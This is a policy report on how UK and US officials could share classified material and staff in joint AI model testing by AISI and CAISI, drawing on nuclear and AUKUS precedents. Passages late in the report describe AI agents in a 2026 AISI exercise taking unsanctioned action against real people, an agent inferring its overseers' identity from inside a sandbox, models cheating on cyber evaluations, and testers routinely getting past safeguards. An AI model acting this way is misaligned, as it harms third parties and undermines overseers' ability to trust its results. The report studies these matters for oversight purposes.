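An approved visit limits the chemist to one subject, a few named sites and at most a year. British and American nuclear weapons scientists have had a longer-lasting arrangement since 1958. More recently, AUKUS, the submarine and defence technology pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, has removed the need for some American export licences, in one case for people who hold a British or Australian clearance. Neither arrangement turns a British clearance into an American one. They save time mainly because officials decide in advance what people may share and with whom.

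### The Mutual Defence Agreement

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but a 1946 US law stopped the two countries from sharing nuclear information. They resumed sharing it after signing the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* recounts. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive such agreement the United States has with any country. The agreement covers nuclear weapons, naval nuclear propulsion and "nuclear threat reduction", which includes work against nuclear terrorism.

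The amended treaty text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, allows the two governments to exchange information on these subjects, for most purposes, only if they jointly decide it is necessary. For weapon design, the supplying country decides, after consulting the other, whether its partner needs the information. The supplier must also conclude that sharing poses no unreasonable risk to its own security. It can specify which categories of people may see the information, and the recipient generally cannot pass it to a third country without permission.

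Much of the daily exchange happens in joint working groups, each covering a technical subject. In 1997 the defence minister James Arbuthnot called them the "focal points for technical exchanges", according to *Mutual Defence Agreement* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. His list included warhead physics, nuclear materials, computational technology and nuclear counter-terrorism. At least ten of his subjects reappeared in a ministerial answer in Hansard (2003), so the groups seem to have kept to the same fields for years. The exchange is mainly between Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and three American laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia).

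A British warhead physicist who wants to discuss her results at Los Alamos still needs a security assurance. In it, the British government must confirm both her clearance level and her specific authority to receive atomic information from the United States under the agreement.

Her visit is exempt from the Energy Department's ordinary rules for foreign visitors. The department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) leaves visits under the agreement to separate "Administrative Arrangements", which do not seem to be public. If AISI's chemist came to the same laboratory for unclassified research, the ordinary rules would apply. She would have to supply a CV covering every job since she was 18, and an American official would need to approve her access. If the subject was sensitive, the approval could last no more than two years.

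The Department of Energy has required a treaty or similar agreement for classified visits by foreigners since at least 2004, when it issued *Classified Visits Involving Foreign Nationals*. Its current order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), keeps that principle and lets the energy secretary choose which offices enforce it.

Even an American clearance does not automatically give access to Restricted Data, the US legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), which the 2026 order replaced, required an official at the site to decide whether access by a visitor with another agency's clearance would endanger national security. A cleared CAISI scientist would have needed that decision, because CAISI staff work for the Commerce Department.

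### Who approves an exchange

On the American side, most decisions about sharing atomic information go through the Joint Atomic Information Exchange Group (JAIEG). It answers to one senior official in the Defense Department and one in the Energy Department. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Foreign Governments and Regional Defense Organizations* (2011), last revised in 2020, sets out the normal procedure:

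1. The American office that wants to share the information decides whether the recipient needs to know it, and checks that other offices have authorised the release of any parts they control.
2. It sends the proposed disclosure to JAIEG.
3. JAIEG checks that the disclosure fits an approved programme of cooperation and breaks no policy limit. It also checks for a "statutory determination", a written finding by the president, or someone acting with the president's authority, that the cooperation will promote national security without unreasonable risk.
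4. JAIEG's chief, or the deputy when the chief is away, authorises or refuses it.

An office that disagrees with a refusal can appeal to the senior official in its own department. The instruction sets no deadline for any of this, and there seem to be no public figures on how long JAIEG takes.

Through the joint working groups, American nuclear weapons laboratories may send atomic information directly to their British partners, within the limits of a statutory determination that already authorises its release. This is probably the most useful difference from an ordinary classified visit, for which someone has to find or obtain a disclosure decision. JAIEG gives the laboratories detailed guidance, monitors what they do and keeps records of what they send.

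JAIEG also has a procedure for unscripted conversations. If the American office cannot supply the exact text in advance, it submits guidelines on which areas the speakers may discuss, and JAIEG decides on that basis. Afterwards the office must send JAIEG a transcript or detailed summary of all the atomic information the speakers disclosed. A similar procedure would suit AI testing, because testers cannot know beforehand how a model will answer or what an expert will have to explain to mark the answer.

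Two subjects have their own authorities. The joint Navy and Energy Department programme controls naval propulsion information. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, handles disclosures about threat reduction through its Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation.

Threat reduction is the part of the agreement closest to the two AI institutes' work. If a joint test examined whether a model could help terrorists build a nuclear device, the agreement might well cover the secret parts, with specialists from the nuclear laboratories involved. The agreement would not help with the chemist's test, because nerve agents are outside its scope.

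### What the 2024 amendment changed

The best-known change in 2024 was the removal of the agreement's expiry date, which has little to do with people. The provisions for transferring materials and equipment had lasted ten years at a time, and the latest term was due to end on 31 December 2024. The provisions for exchanging information already had no time limit. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* explains that removing the expiry date makes the whole agreement enduring.

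The changes to definitions matter more for cleared staff. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) lists what the two countries may exchange alongside atomic information, including other classified information, export-controlled technical data and some sensitive unclassified material. It also counts British material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE as classified, although that marking ranks below SECRET and has no exact American equivalent. The two governments must agree procedures for Americans to protect it.

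The amendment expressly includes threat reduction and the security of the nuclear weapons workforce and sites in the agreement's purposes. In his letter to Congress, published by the White House as *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), President Biden wrote that the revisions matched current practice on several subjects, including "personnel security". The amendment never mentions clearances, and each country still applies its own internal process before it releases anything, although the reference to personnel security could be read as a step towards shared clearances.

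The amendment was not yet in force when the Foreign Office published it in July 2024. By November, the Department of Energy counted it among the agreement's ten amendments.

### AUKUS and the clearance condition

American arms export rules normally require a licence to send a "defence article" abroad. The term includes technical data, so a company may need a licence to show a foreign engineer a design. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) introduced an exemption for the three AUKUS countries from 1 September 2024. The final version, the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), followed on 30 December 2025.

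The main exemption concerns organisations and sets no clearance condition for individuals. Its text is in *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Rules for employees with other nationalities are in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*.

| Exemption | What it covers | Who can use it | Clearance condition |
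|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between AUKUS countries (section 126.7) | Classified and unclassified defence articles, apart from an excluded list | Registered American companies, national government departments, and approved British and Australian organisations | None in the exemption, but each country's rules for classified material still apply |
| Employees with other nationalities (section 126.18(d)) | Unclassified defence articles | Regular employees whose only nationalities are from NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland | None |
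| Employees with other nationalities, where a country's own laws rule out section 126.18(d) (section 126.18(a) to (c)) | Unclassified defence articles | Regular employees of an organisation authorised to receive the articles | A clearance from the host country's government, or screening and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Dual nationals (section 126.18(e)) | Classified defence articles | British or Australian citizens with a second nationality who belong to or work for a qualifying organisation | Equivalent to US SECRET or above |

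The dual-national rule recognises allied clearances narrowly, by requiring "a security clearance approved by Australia, the United Kingdom, or the United States" for access to classified articles. A clearance is never compulsory for unclassified articles, but it is one option if a country's laws prevent an employer from using section 126.18(d). The employer can then share the articles with its staff either by requiring a clearance from the host country's government or by screening staff and using non-disclosure agreements.

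American export law in effect treats showing an item to an employee with a second nationality as another transfer abroad, which may need its own approval. If the chemist were both British and French, the dual-national rule could let her employer show her, without a further licence, a classified American defence article that it already lawfully held. Her DV would meet the clearance condition, and SC probably would too. She would have to be in one of the three countries unless she was in their armed forces.

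She would still need a reason to see the item. Its release marking and the British limits on dual nationals would also apply. Her colleague, the French software engineer, cannot use the dual-national rule because he is not a British citizen. He could receive only unclassified items under the rules for other nationalities.

The December 2025 version confirmed that British national government departments and their regular employees qualify. AISI, now part of the Cabinet Office, therefore appears eligible, and so does CAISI as part of the Commerce Department. But the exemption helps only if they are exchanging a defence article. Secret technical data about a weapon might count as one, but a commercial AI model is much less likely to.

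By then more than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined the list of approved users. But the excluded list still matters, and the Department of State, after checking three months of licence requests for the two countries, estimated that about 18% concerned items on it. The department decided those requests in 16.6 days on average. It does not seem to have published how many people have used the dual-national rule, so the rule's practical effect is hard to judge.

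It is unclear from public sources whether the governments reached or proposed a broader agreement in 2025 or 2026 to recognise each other's clearances. The State Department refers to separate agreements with Britain and Australia, but these cover how organisations become approved users and what they must do to comply. A company's place on the list of approved users does not give its staff a clearance.

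### Which conditions AISI and CAISI meet

The two cases have five conditions between them that make access by people easier, although AUKUS manages without one of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons work | AUKUS export rules | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The 1958 agreement and the US Atomic Energy Act | US arms export law and regulations | Partly: their 2024 agreement to cooperate, and the 1961 agreement that protects shared secrets |
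| Defined subject | Set purposes and technical fields | Defence articles, minus an excluded list | Partly: testing models for several very different dangers |
| Named sites | Mainly three American laboratories and one British establishment | None, but the activity must normally stay within the three countries | None made public for classified joint work |
| Stable group of people | Long-running joint working groups | Regular employees of qualifying organisations | Partly: both have staff teams, but no standing cleared group is public |
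| Authority able to approve release | JAIEG, or a separate office for propulsion and threat reduction | The State Department, for export licences only | None of their own for other agencies' secrets |

The lack of named sites should be the easiest gap to close. AISI and CAISI could choose one approved site in each country and keep using it, which would also make recurring visit requests more useful. Keeping a stable group would be harder, because some specialists join government for fixed periods and CAISI borrows experts from other agencies. But the institutes would not need to keep everyone, since four or five cleared people on each side who worked together on every chemical test would already resemble a small working group.

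The lack of a release authority is the most serious gap. JAIEG can work because two departments control the release of American atomic information and JAIEG, as a joint body, can decide for both. The secrets in AI tests have many more owners. An intelligence agency may own information about a software flaw, while a defence laboratory owns data about a nerve agent. A new committee at CAISI would mostly forward requests unless these owners gave it the power to release their information, and they have good reason to be reluctant.

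A full treaty on the nuclear model is probably unnecessary. Nuclear weapons information needs special treatment because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it separately, and the Department of Defense handles other classified military information under a different directive. The agency that owns the nerve agent data could start by approving a one-year exchange between named staff at two sites. They could share test questions, correct answers and scores, classified up to SECRET, for an agreed list of chemicals. The testers would record anything they disclosed in conversation, as the nuclear offices do.

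This would help the chemist more than wider recognition of her DV, but officials would have to judge the risk before seeing every question. Testing a new model might also lead into chemistry that the approval did not cover, and the testers would then have to stop and ask again. Cyber tests would be harder to fit into such a scheme. A secret software flaw loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of it and fixes it, so an intelligence agency will probably want to decide on each flaw separately.

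## What UK and US staff need at each step of a joint model test

The nuclear laboratories have a treaty that settles many questions of access before anyone travels. AISI and CAISI have a memorandum from April 2024, and have since published three joint tests. In their public summaries of those tests, they do not mention anyone in one country reading the other's classified documents, which a test built on secret questions would require. Some steps in such a test would depend on a company's contract and others on a government's rules.

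### The April 2024 memorandum

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, with immediate effect, according to the US Department of Commerce. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the text, which is mostly a list of intentions. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, including methods, infrastructure and processes, and to run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They also planned to collaborate on research and "explore personnel exchanges".

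UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* mentions sharing access to models, which the published summary does not promise. Sharing access would be hard because the companies own the models, and an institute normally cannot pass on to its partner the access a company has given it.

The summary also doesn't mention classified information or clearances. The institutes intend to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so both main obstacles remain. National laws include the rules on secret documents, and contracts include each institute's agreements with AI companies. An AISI researcher can't use the memorandum to obtain a NOFORN document, and CAISI can't use it to obtain a model that a company has shown only to AISI.

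### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Within seven months, the institutes had exceeded the minimum they set themselves by testing a model before its release. They had early access to both Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI, as the institutes were then named, ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how staff first tried out early versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults and corrected the prompts and software. They then ran the full set and wrote up what they found. The two teams helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results.

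The table gives the main results for both models, including those from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are for the best older model each institute tested for comparison.

| Model and subject | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, cyber | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 36% of "apprentice" tasks, from a set of 47 challenges (29%) |
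| Sonnet, biology | Well below human experts on most public questions; sometimes above them with software tools | Not published |
| Sonnet, software and AI development | 57% of the best human improvement to AI models (48%) | 66% on software engineering (64%); 47% on general reasoning (35%) |
| Sonnet, safeguards | Testers got past them in most cases | Testers routinely got past them |
| o1, cyber | 45% of the same 40 challenges (35%) | 36% of "apprentice" tasks (46%) |
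| o1, biology | Similar to the best older models | Not published |
| o1, software and AI development | 48% of the best human improvement (49%) | 50% on software engineering (67%); 57% on general reasoning (58%) |

CAISI built its half of the joint test from public material. Its cyber challenges came from Cybench, a set of puzzles from professional hacking competitions, and its biology questions from LAB-Bench, a set of nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. AISI relied more on its own tasks, including 32 of its 47 cyber challenges. These tasks were private, but nothing suggests that they were classified.

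AISI withheld its biology findings both times without giving a reason, so the decision does not prove that classification limited the tests. The findings may have contained secret material, or AISI may have thought that publishing them would help someone do harm. It may also have promised the companies confidentiality.

The scores are less precise than they look. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on AISI's apprentice tasks in November and 46% in December, when it was the best of the older models. The December test had only 13 tasks at that level, so one task moved the score by almost eight points. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give two figures for o1 in their technical report on the model, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The table uses the lower figure, which also appears in the shorter public account.

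AISI graded the difficulty of its cyber tasks from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. Only two tasks reached level 4, the level of an experienced professional, and none reached levels 5 or 6. AISI said it is inherently difficult to automate a test of what state hackers can do. Secret knowledge from an intelligence agency might help fill that gap, although AISI did not attribute the gap to secrecy.

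CAISI had help from people who very probably held clearances. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of o1 and the older models attempting the public challenges. They judged how realistic the tasks were and where each model was strong or weak. This is a simple way to bring classified experience into an unclassified test, because an NSA officer can say that a puzzle is nothing like a real intrusion without explaining how she knows. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology.

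### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the US government set up a permanent body for this kind of help, the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the NSA, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the founding members. The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Every member NIST names is American, so AISI has to reach these experts through CAISI or British agencies that already work with them.

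Both institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists cyber, biology and chemistry as test subjects for both. In related work that year, CAISI looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while AISI examined the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary collaborations with both institutes. These arrangements seem closer to two governments testing the same products under separate agreements than to the shared exercises of 2024.

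In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology memorandum. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom includes "exchanging talent between the Institutes". The governments had promised to explore exchanges seventeen months earlier and were still describing them as something to advance, which suggests that few had taken place. The new promise also depends on trade politics. According to Verdict, a technology news site, the memorandum takes effect alongside progress on a broader economic deal.

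The AI Security Institute's list of posts includes no joint model report with CAISI between December 2024 and July 2026. It does include an international exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025. The institutes may have done more together in private, since the list would not show tests of models that companies never released.

NIST's announcement of the May 2026 deals, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI action plan. Those partnerships are with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told Axios they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure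 what a model can do rather than what its safeguards allow.

NIST did not say whether foreign evaluators could join the classified testing that the new agreements support. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are also separate from CAISI's. A British tester joining a classified test in the United States would therefore need to know which agreement covered her, and this is not clear from public sources.

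The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

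The order gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. CAISI may contribute a lot in practice, but it does not control the classified benchmark and could not offer it to AISI on its own authority. GCHQ, which already deals with the NSA, may be a more natural British partner than AISI. The order names no allied government, and it neither allows nor forbids sharing the results with one.

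UK AISI and CAISI published their third joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on 23 July 2026. They tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI had released a week earlier, on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks on turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the leading models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

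They also used a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The institutes shared the Kimi K3 test more closely than those of 2024, publishing a single set of results under both names. The test was also narrower, covering only cyber, and the way the model was hosted restricted which tests they could run. They published four days before Moonshot planned to make the model available for download, so they probably had to use it on someone else's computers. That is acceptable for public tasks but not for secret questions.

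### The limit at each step

| Step | Limit in an ordinary test | Added limit when material is secret | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Company contract, unless anyone can download it | A secure computer that the company also trusts | Good: companies set the dates and versions |
| Writing the tasks | Few, if the science is published | Clearance; release marking for the other country's staff | Indirect: AISI requires DV for several chem-bio posts |
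| Running them | Company contract, for versions without filters | Secure computer | CAISI's 2026 agreements support classified testing |
| Scoring by experts | Finding the experts | Clearance and release marking | NSA and CISA experts scrutinised o1, but on public tasks |
| Sharing results | Company contract | Release marking | The 2024 memorandum defers to laws and contracts |
| Briefing ministers or companies | Company contract, for unreleased models | Release marking for ministers abroad; clearance for company staff | The institutes briefed Anthropic and OpenAI; the 2026 order lets officials share classified assessments "as appropriate" |

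The evidence is much better for company contracts than for the other three limits. No public account of a joint test describes a delay caused by a release marking or a missing clearance. Such delays may be rare, or the institutes may have avoided them by choosing public tasks. Officials would also be unlikely to publicise one.

#### Getting and running the model

The company decides whether a test happens. In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, although AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. When a company agrees to a test, testers get little time. AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for seven days before its launch in 2025, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in miclchen's personal newsletter.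 The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A British visit to an American defence site normally needs seven weeks' notice, which is longer than even the 30 days in the June order. So if a joint test needs someone to travel, the institutes have to arrange the visit before they know when the model will arrive, and perhaps before they know which model it will be. Any tester who needs DV must also have it before the model arrives, because the clearance takes three months and the test lasts only two weeks.

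Secret questions also make the test harder to run. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a large cyber exercise in its own research environment. The developers had agreed to have their filters off, and AISI deliberately allowed access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it. During the exercise, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. A computer approved for secret work would normally have no open internet connection, which would have prevented the incident but made the test less like a real attack.

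An isolated computer can also help protect the details of a secret test, which could leak to an AI agent through file names or network addresses even if nobody types anything sensitive into the prompt. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent inside a sealed-off part of its platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, an operator's identity and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

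The company also has secrets to protect. To run a closed model on a government computer, it may have to hand over the model itself, which is probably its most valuable property. The June order allows for conditions on cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk", which a company could reasonably use to limit who has access to the model. The chemist might therefore need the company's agreement even after satisfying both governments.

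#### Scoring, sharing and briefing

Staff who score answers to secret questions need clearance, even though they only read what the model wrote. If the model answers correctly, its answer contains the secret, so the transcript and any marking guide need the same protection as the question. The developer's own engineers can't read what their model produced unless they hold clearances and the agency that owns the secret agrees.

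This makes it awkward to brief a company. CAISI could tell a developer that its model gives dangerous help with one stage of making a nerve agent, but might not be able to say which question exposed it, leaving the developer with little idea what to fix. An expert who has seen the original questions would have to write unclassified ones that trigger the same behaviour.

Ministers mostly need a judgement about risk rather than the transcripts. American officials could use a short paragraph marked SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR to tell a British minister that a model is dangerous. Such a paragraph is much easier to approve for release than the test questions behind it, but AISI's advisers could find it hard to answer the minister's follow-up questions if they had seen only that paragraph.

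The contracts can also prevent the institutes from sharing results that no government has classified. If a company shows CAISI an unreleased model under a confidentiality clause, CAISI may have to ask the company before it gives AISI the scores. AISI may have its own agreement to test the same model, but these agreements do not by themselves allow the institutes to share results. This ought to be the easiest obstacle to remove. Each institute could ask for a standard clause that names the other as a permitted recipient of results, and a company that already works with both has little reason to refuse.

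### A biology task set marked NOFORN

A hypothetical joint test measures an unreleased model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. An Energy Department laboratory has written 60 questions, all marked SECRET//NOFORN. AISI wants its virologist to help grade the answers. She holds DV, a higher clearance than she needs, and the Americans have accepted a security assurance for her. The company has given both institutes 14 days with the model.

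The UK staff member can't open the file, so CAISI asks the laboratory to review the questions for release to Britain, and the laboratory agrees to try. There are no public figures for how long such a review takes. If it took three weeks, because a specialist had to check each question against its sources, the company would have taken the model back by then.

The Americans run the test without her, on an approved computer, and mark 33 of the 60 answers correct, or 55%. They get permission to send her that one number. A week after the test ends, the laboratory releases 40 of the questions and the model's answers to them, but withholds the 20 that reveal most.

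She finds that the model got 26 of the 40 right, or 65%. Subtracting that from the overall score shows that it got 7 of the other 20 right, or 35%. The laboratory may not have meant to reveal this, and a careful release officer would have considered the two numbers together. Without the overall score, she would have known only the 65% and overestimated the model. The questions an agency withholds are unlikely to be a random sample, so results on the released questions will often be misleading about the whole test.

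She then marks the 40 answers herself and rejects four that the Americans accepted, because in her experience the method would fail in a real laboratory. The score on those questions drops from 65% to 55%. With 40 questions, the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty from having a limited number of questions) is about 7.5 percentage points:

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.075

Her corrections therefore matter more than chance differences in which questions the laboratory wrote. If the Americans graded the withheld questions just as generously, about one of the seven answers they accepted there is also wrong, but she has no way to check.

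An earlier request would have helped. The questions do not depend on the model, so the laboratory could have reviewed them months before and used the released version on every later model. AI companies now release models so often that one review could serve several tests in a year. The question set would lose its value once models could answer nearly all of it, and each new reader adds some risk of a leak. Even so, early release is probably the most useful thing the two institutes could arrange for biology.

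Even then, the virologist would need an approved computer in Britain. Reading the answers would also require the company's consent, because they came from an unreleased model.

### Sharing results without sharing the questions

When an agency refuses to release a task set, the institutes can still learn something together, but each method loses different information.

#### Unclassified substitutes

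CAISI has used two public question sets, LAB-Bench and Cybench. Anyone can repeat these tests, and both sets come with some record of how well people do, including scores from experts with doctorates for LAB-Bench. But a public set cannot show whether a model can supply the one step that published science leaves out. Its questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly measures memorization. AISI wrote some of its cyber tasks privately for that reason.

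It is harder to know how well the substitute set predicts results on the secret one. The Americans could check by running both sets on, say, ten older models and telling AISI whether the models ranked in the same order. That would reveal very little about the secret questions. The finding might not hold for a new model that is unusually good at the hidden step, but checking would be better than assuming that the two sets measure the same thing.

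#### Parallel tests with shared scores

Each institute can write its own secret questions, run them on the same model and exchange only the scores. Staff then don't need the other country's clearance or release marking for the questions, though sharing the scores may still need approval.

If the institutes share only scores, the reason for any disagreement is lost. In the o1 test, o1 beat the upgraded Sonnet by 45% to 35% on CAISI's cyber challenges, but Sonnet beat o1 by 46% to 36% on AISI's apprentice tasks. A minister who received only those four numbers would not know which model was better at hacking. The differences were small enough to be chance, but the published details also show that all three of the challenges that only o1 solved in the American test involved cryptography, so its advantage there may have been limited to that skill. If the tasks had been secret, that detail would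 probably have stayed with the Americans.

The institutes could reduce the loss by agreeing on everything except the questions. That would include the software around the model, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. Computing power matters a good deal because the AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit on it changes how capable a model appears. The institutes could also use the same difficulty scale and label each score by subject, if the labels are not secret themselves.

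#### Summaries cleared for release

A written summary can convey more than a score. American experts could tell AISI that a model knew the theory but failed at practical troubleshooting, without quoting any of the test questions. A summary is usually the quickest way to brief ministers, and the NSA's comments on o1 suggest that cleared experts can write usefully about a test in general terms.

Without the transcripts, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would have no way to check how the model got its answers. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a shortcut gets the same mark as one that does the work, and a reader can often tell them apart only by following the steps. A summary covers only what its writers thought to look for, so AISI could send the Americans a list of things to check, including shortcuts, before they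 begin to write.

#### Exchange posts

Sending a person to work with the other team shares the most knowledge, provided they are allowed to see the work. A British virologist who spent a year with an American team would learn how strictly they mark, which questions they distrust and what they no longer bother to test. People rarely write these things down. She could also mark answers during the test instead of weeks later.

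An AISI employee seconded to Washington for a year would still be a foreign national, so NOFORN would apply to her there as it does in London. If much of the team's work carried that marking, she could regularly be excluded. She also could not freely explain the American results she did see to her AISI colleagues, because the release might cover her project and not theirs.

For that reason, an exchange works best alongside a release review. The virologist could help the laboratory prepare a version of its questions that British colleagues are allowed to read, starting with those already marked for release to Britain. She knows which details AISI needs to score an answer properly and which it could do without, so the laboratory might be able to remove less than it would alone.

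## The 2026 US limits on British access to new models

AISI and CAISI can share questions, scores or staff only if both can use the model. The company that built the model normally decides whether they can, but in 2026 US officials increasingly told American companies who should see their newest systems. In September, US officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, but they reportedly dropped the request within weeks. This is the clearest public case of British testers being kept from working on a new model, and security clearances do not seem to have played any part.

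### The June restrictions

President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review on 2 June 2026. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Semafor described the order's reviews, which can last up to 30 days, as "nominally voluntary".

The Commerce Department went further with Anthropic, and by mid-June it had issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models. The department feared that users could get past the models' safeguards, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The company may have had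 no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Downing Street asked for a British exemption from the limits. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported the lobbying on 15 June. Two days later, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington's answer was "zero chance".

Later that month, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that he did not want this to become the long-term arrangement.

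Officials had not yet set up the review process that the executive order described. Gold found that companies were confused about which agency was in charge, because the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic while the White House had approached OpenAI. British officials who wanted an exception were presumably also unsure which agency was in charge.

In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, in a story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can influence who gets a model early without deciding whether its developer may sell it.

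### Whether AISI lost access in June

AISI probably lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for part of June, though neither AISI nor any other public source has confirmed it. The directive covered foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew the models and Britain failed to get an exemption. But as a government tester, AISI may have had a separate arrangement from ordinary customers.

If AISI lost access to Mythos 5 under the restrictions that began in June, it was for less than eight weeks. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the restrictions as temporary. AISI's *Incident Report* shows that AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, with the developer's cyber filters off.

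The June ban also probably did not prevent AISI from testing a model before release. According to Kelly, Anthropic first excluded AISI from pre-release testing in September. If so, AISI had very likely tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before they came out, and the ban could only have interrupted its later work on them. The September restriction was potentially more damaging because it applied while AISI's findings could still change a model before its release.

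### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. Only some US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. AISI did not get the model before its launch.

That same week AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rates "critical" for cyber capability, according to Jones. Either the White House was not yet asking OpenAI to hold models back from Britain, or US agencies had already finished with Astra.

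On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request almost certainly happened, since officials from both countries described it, but its exact terms are not public.

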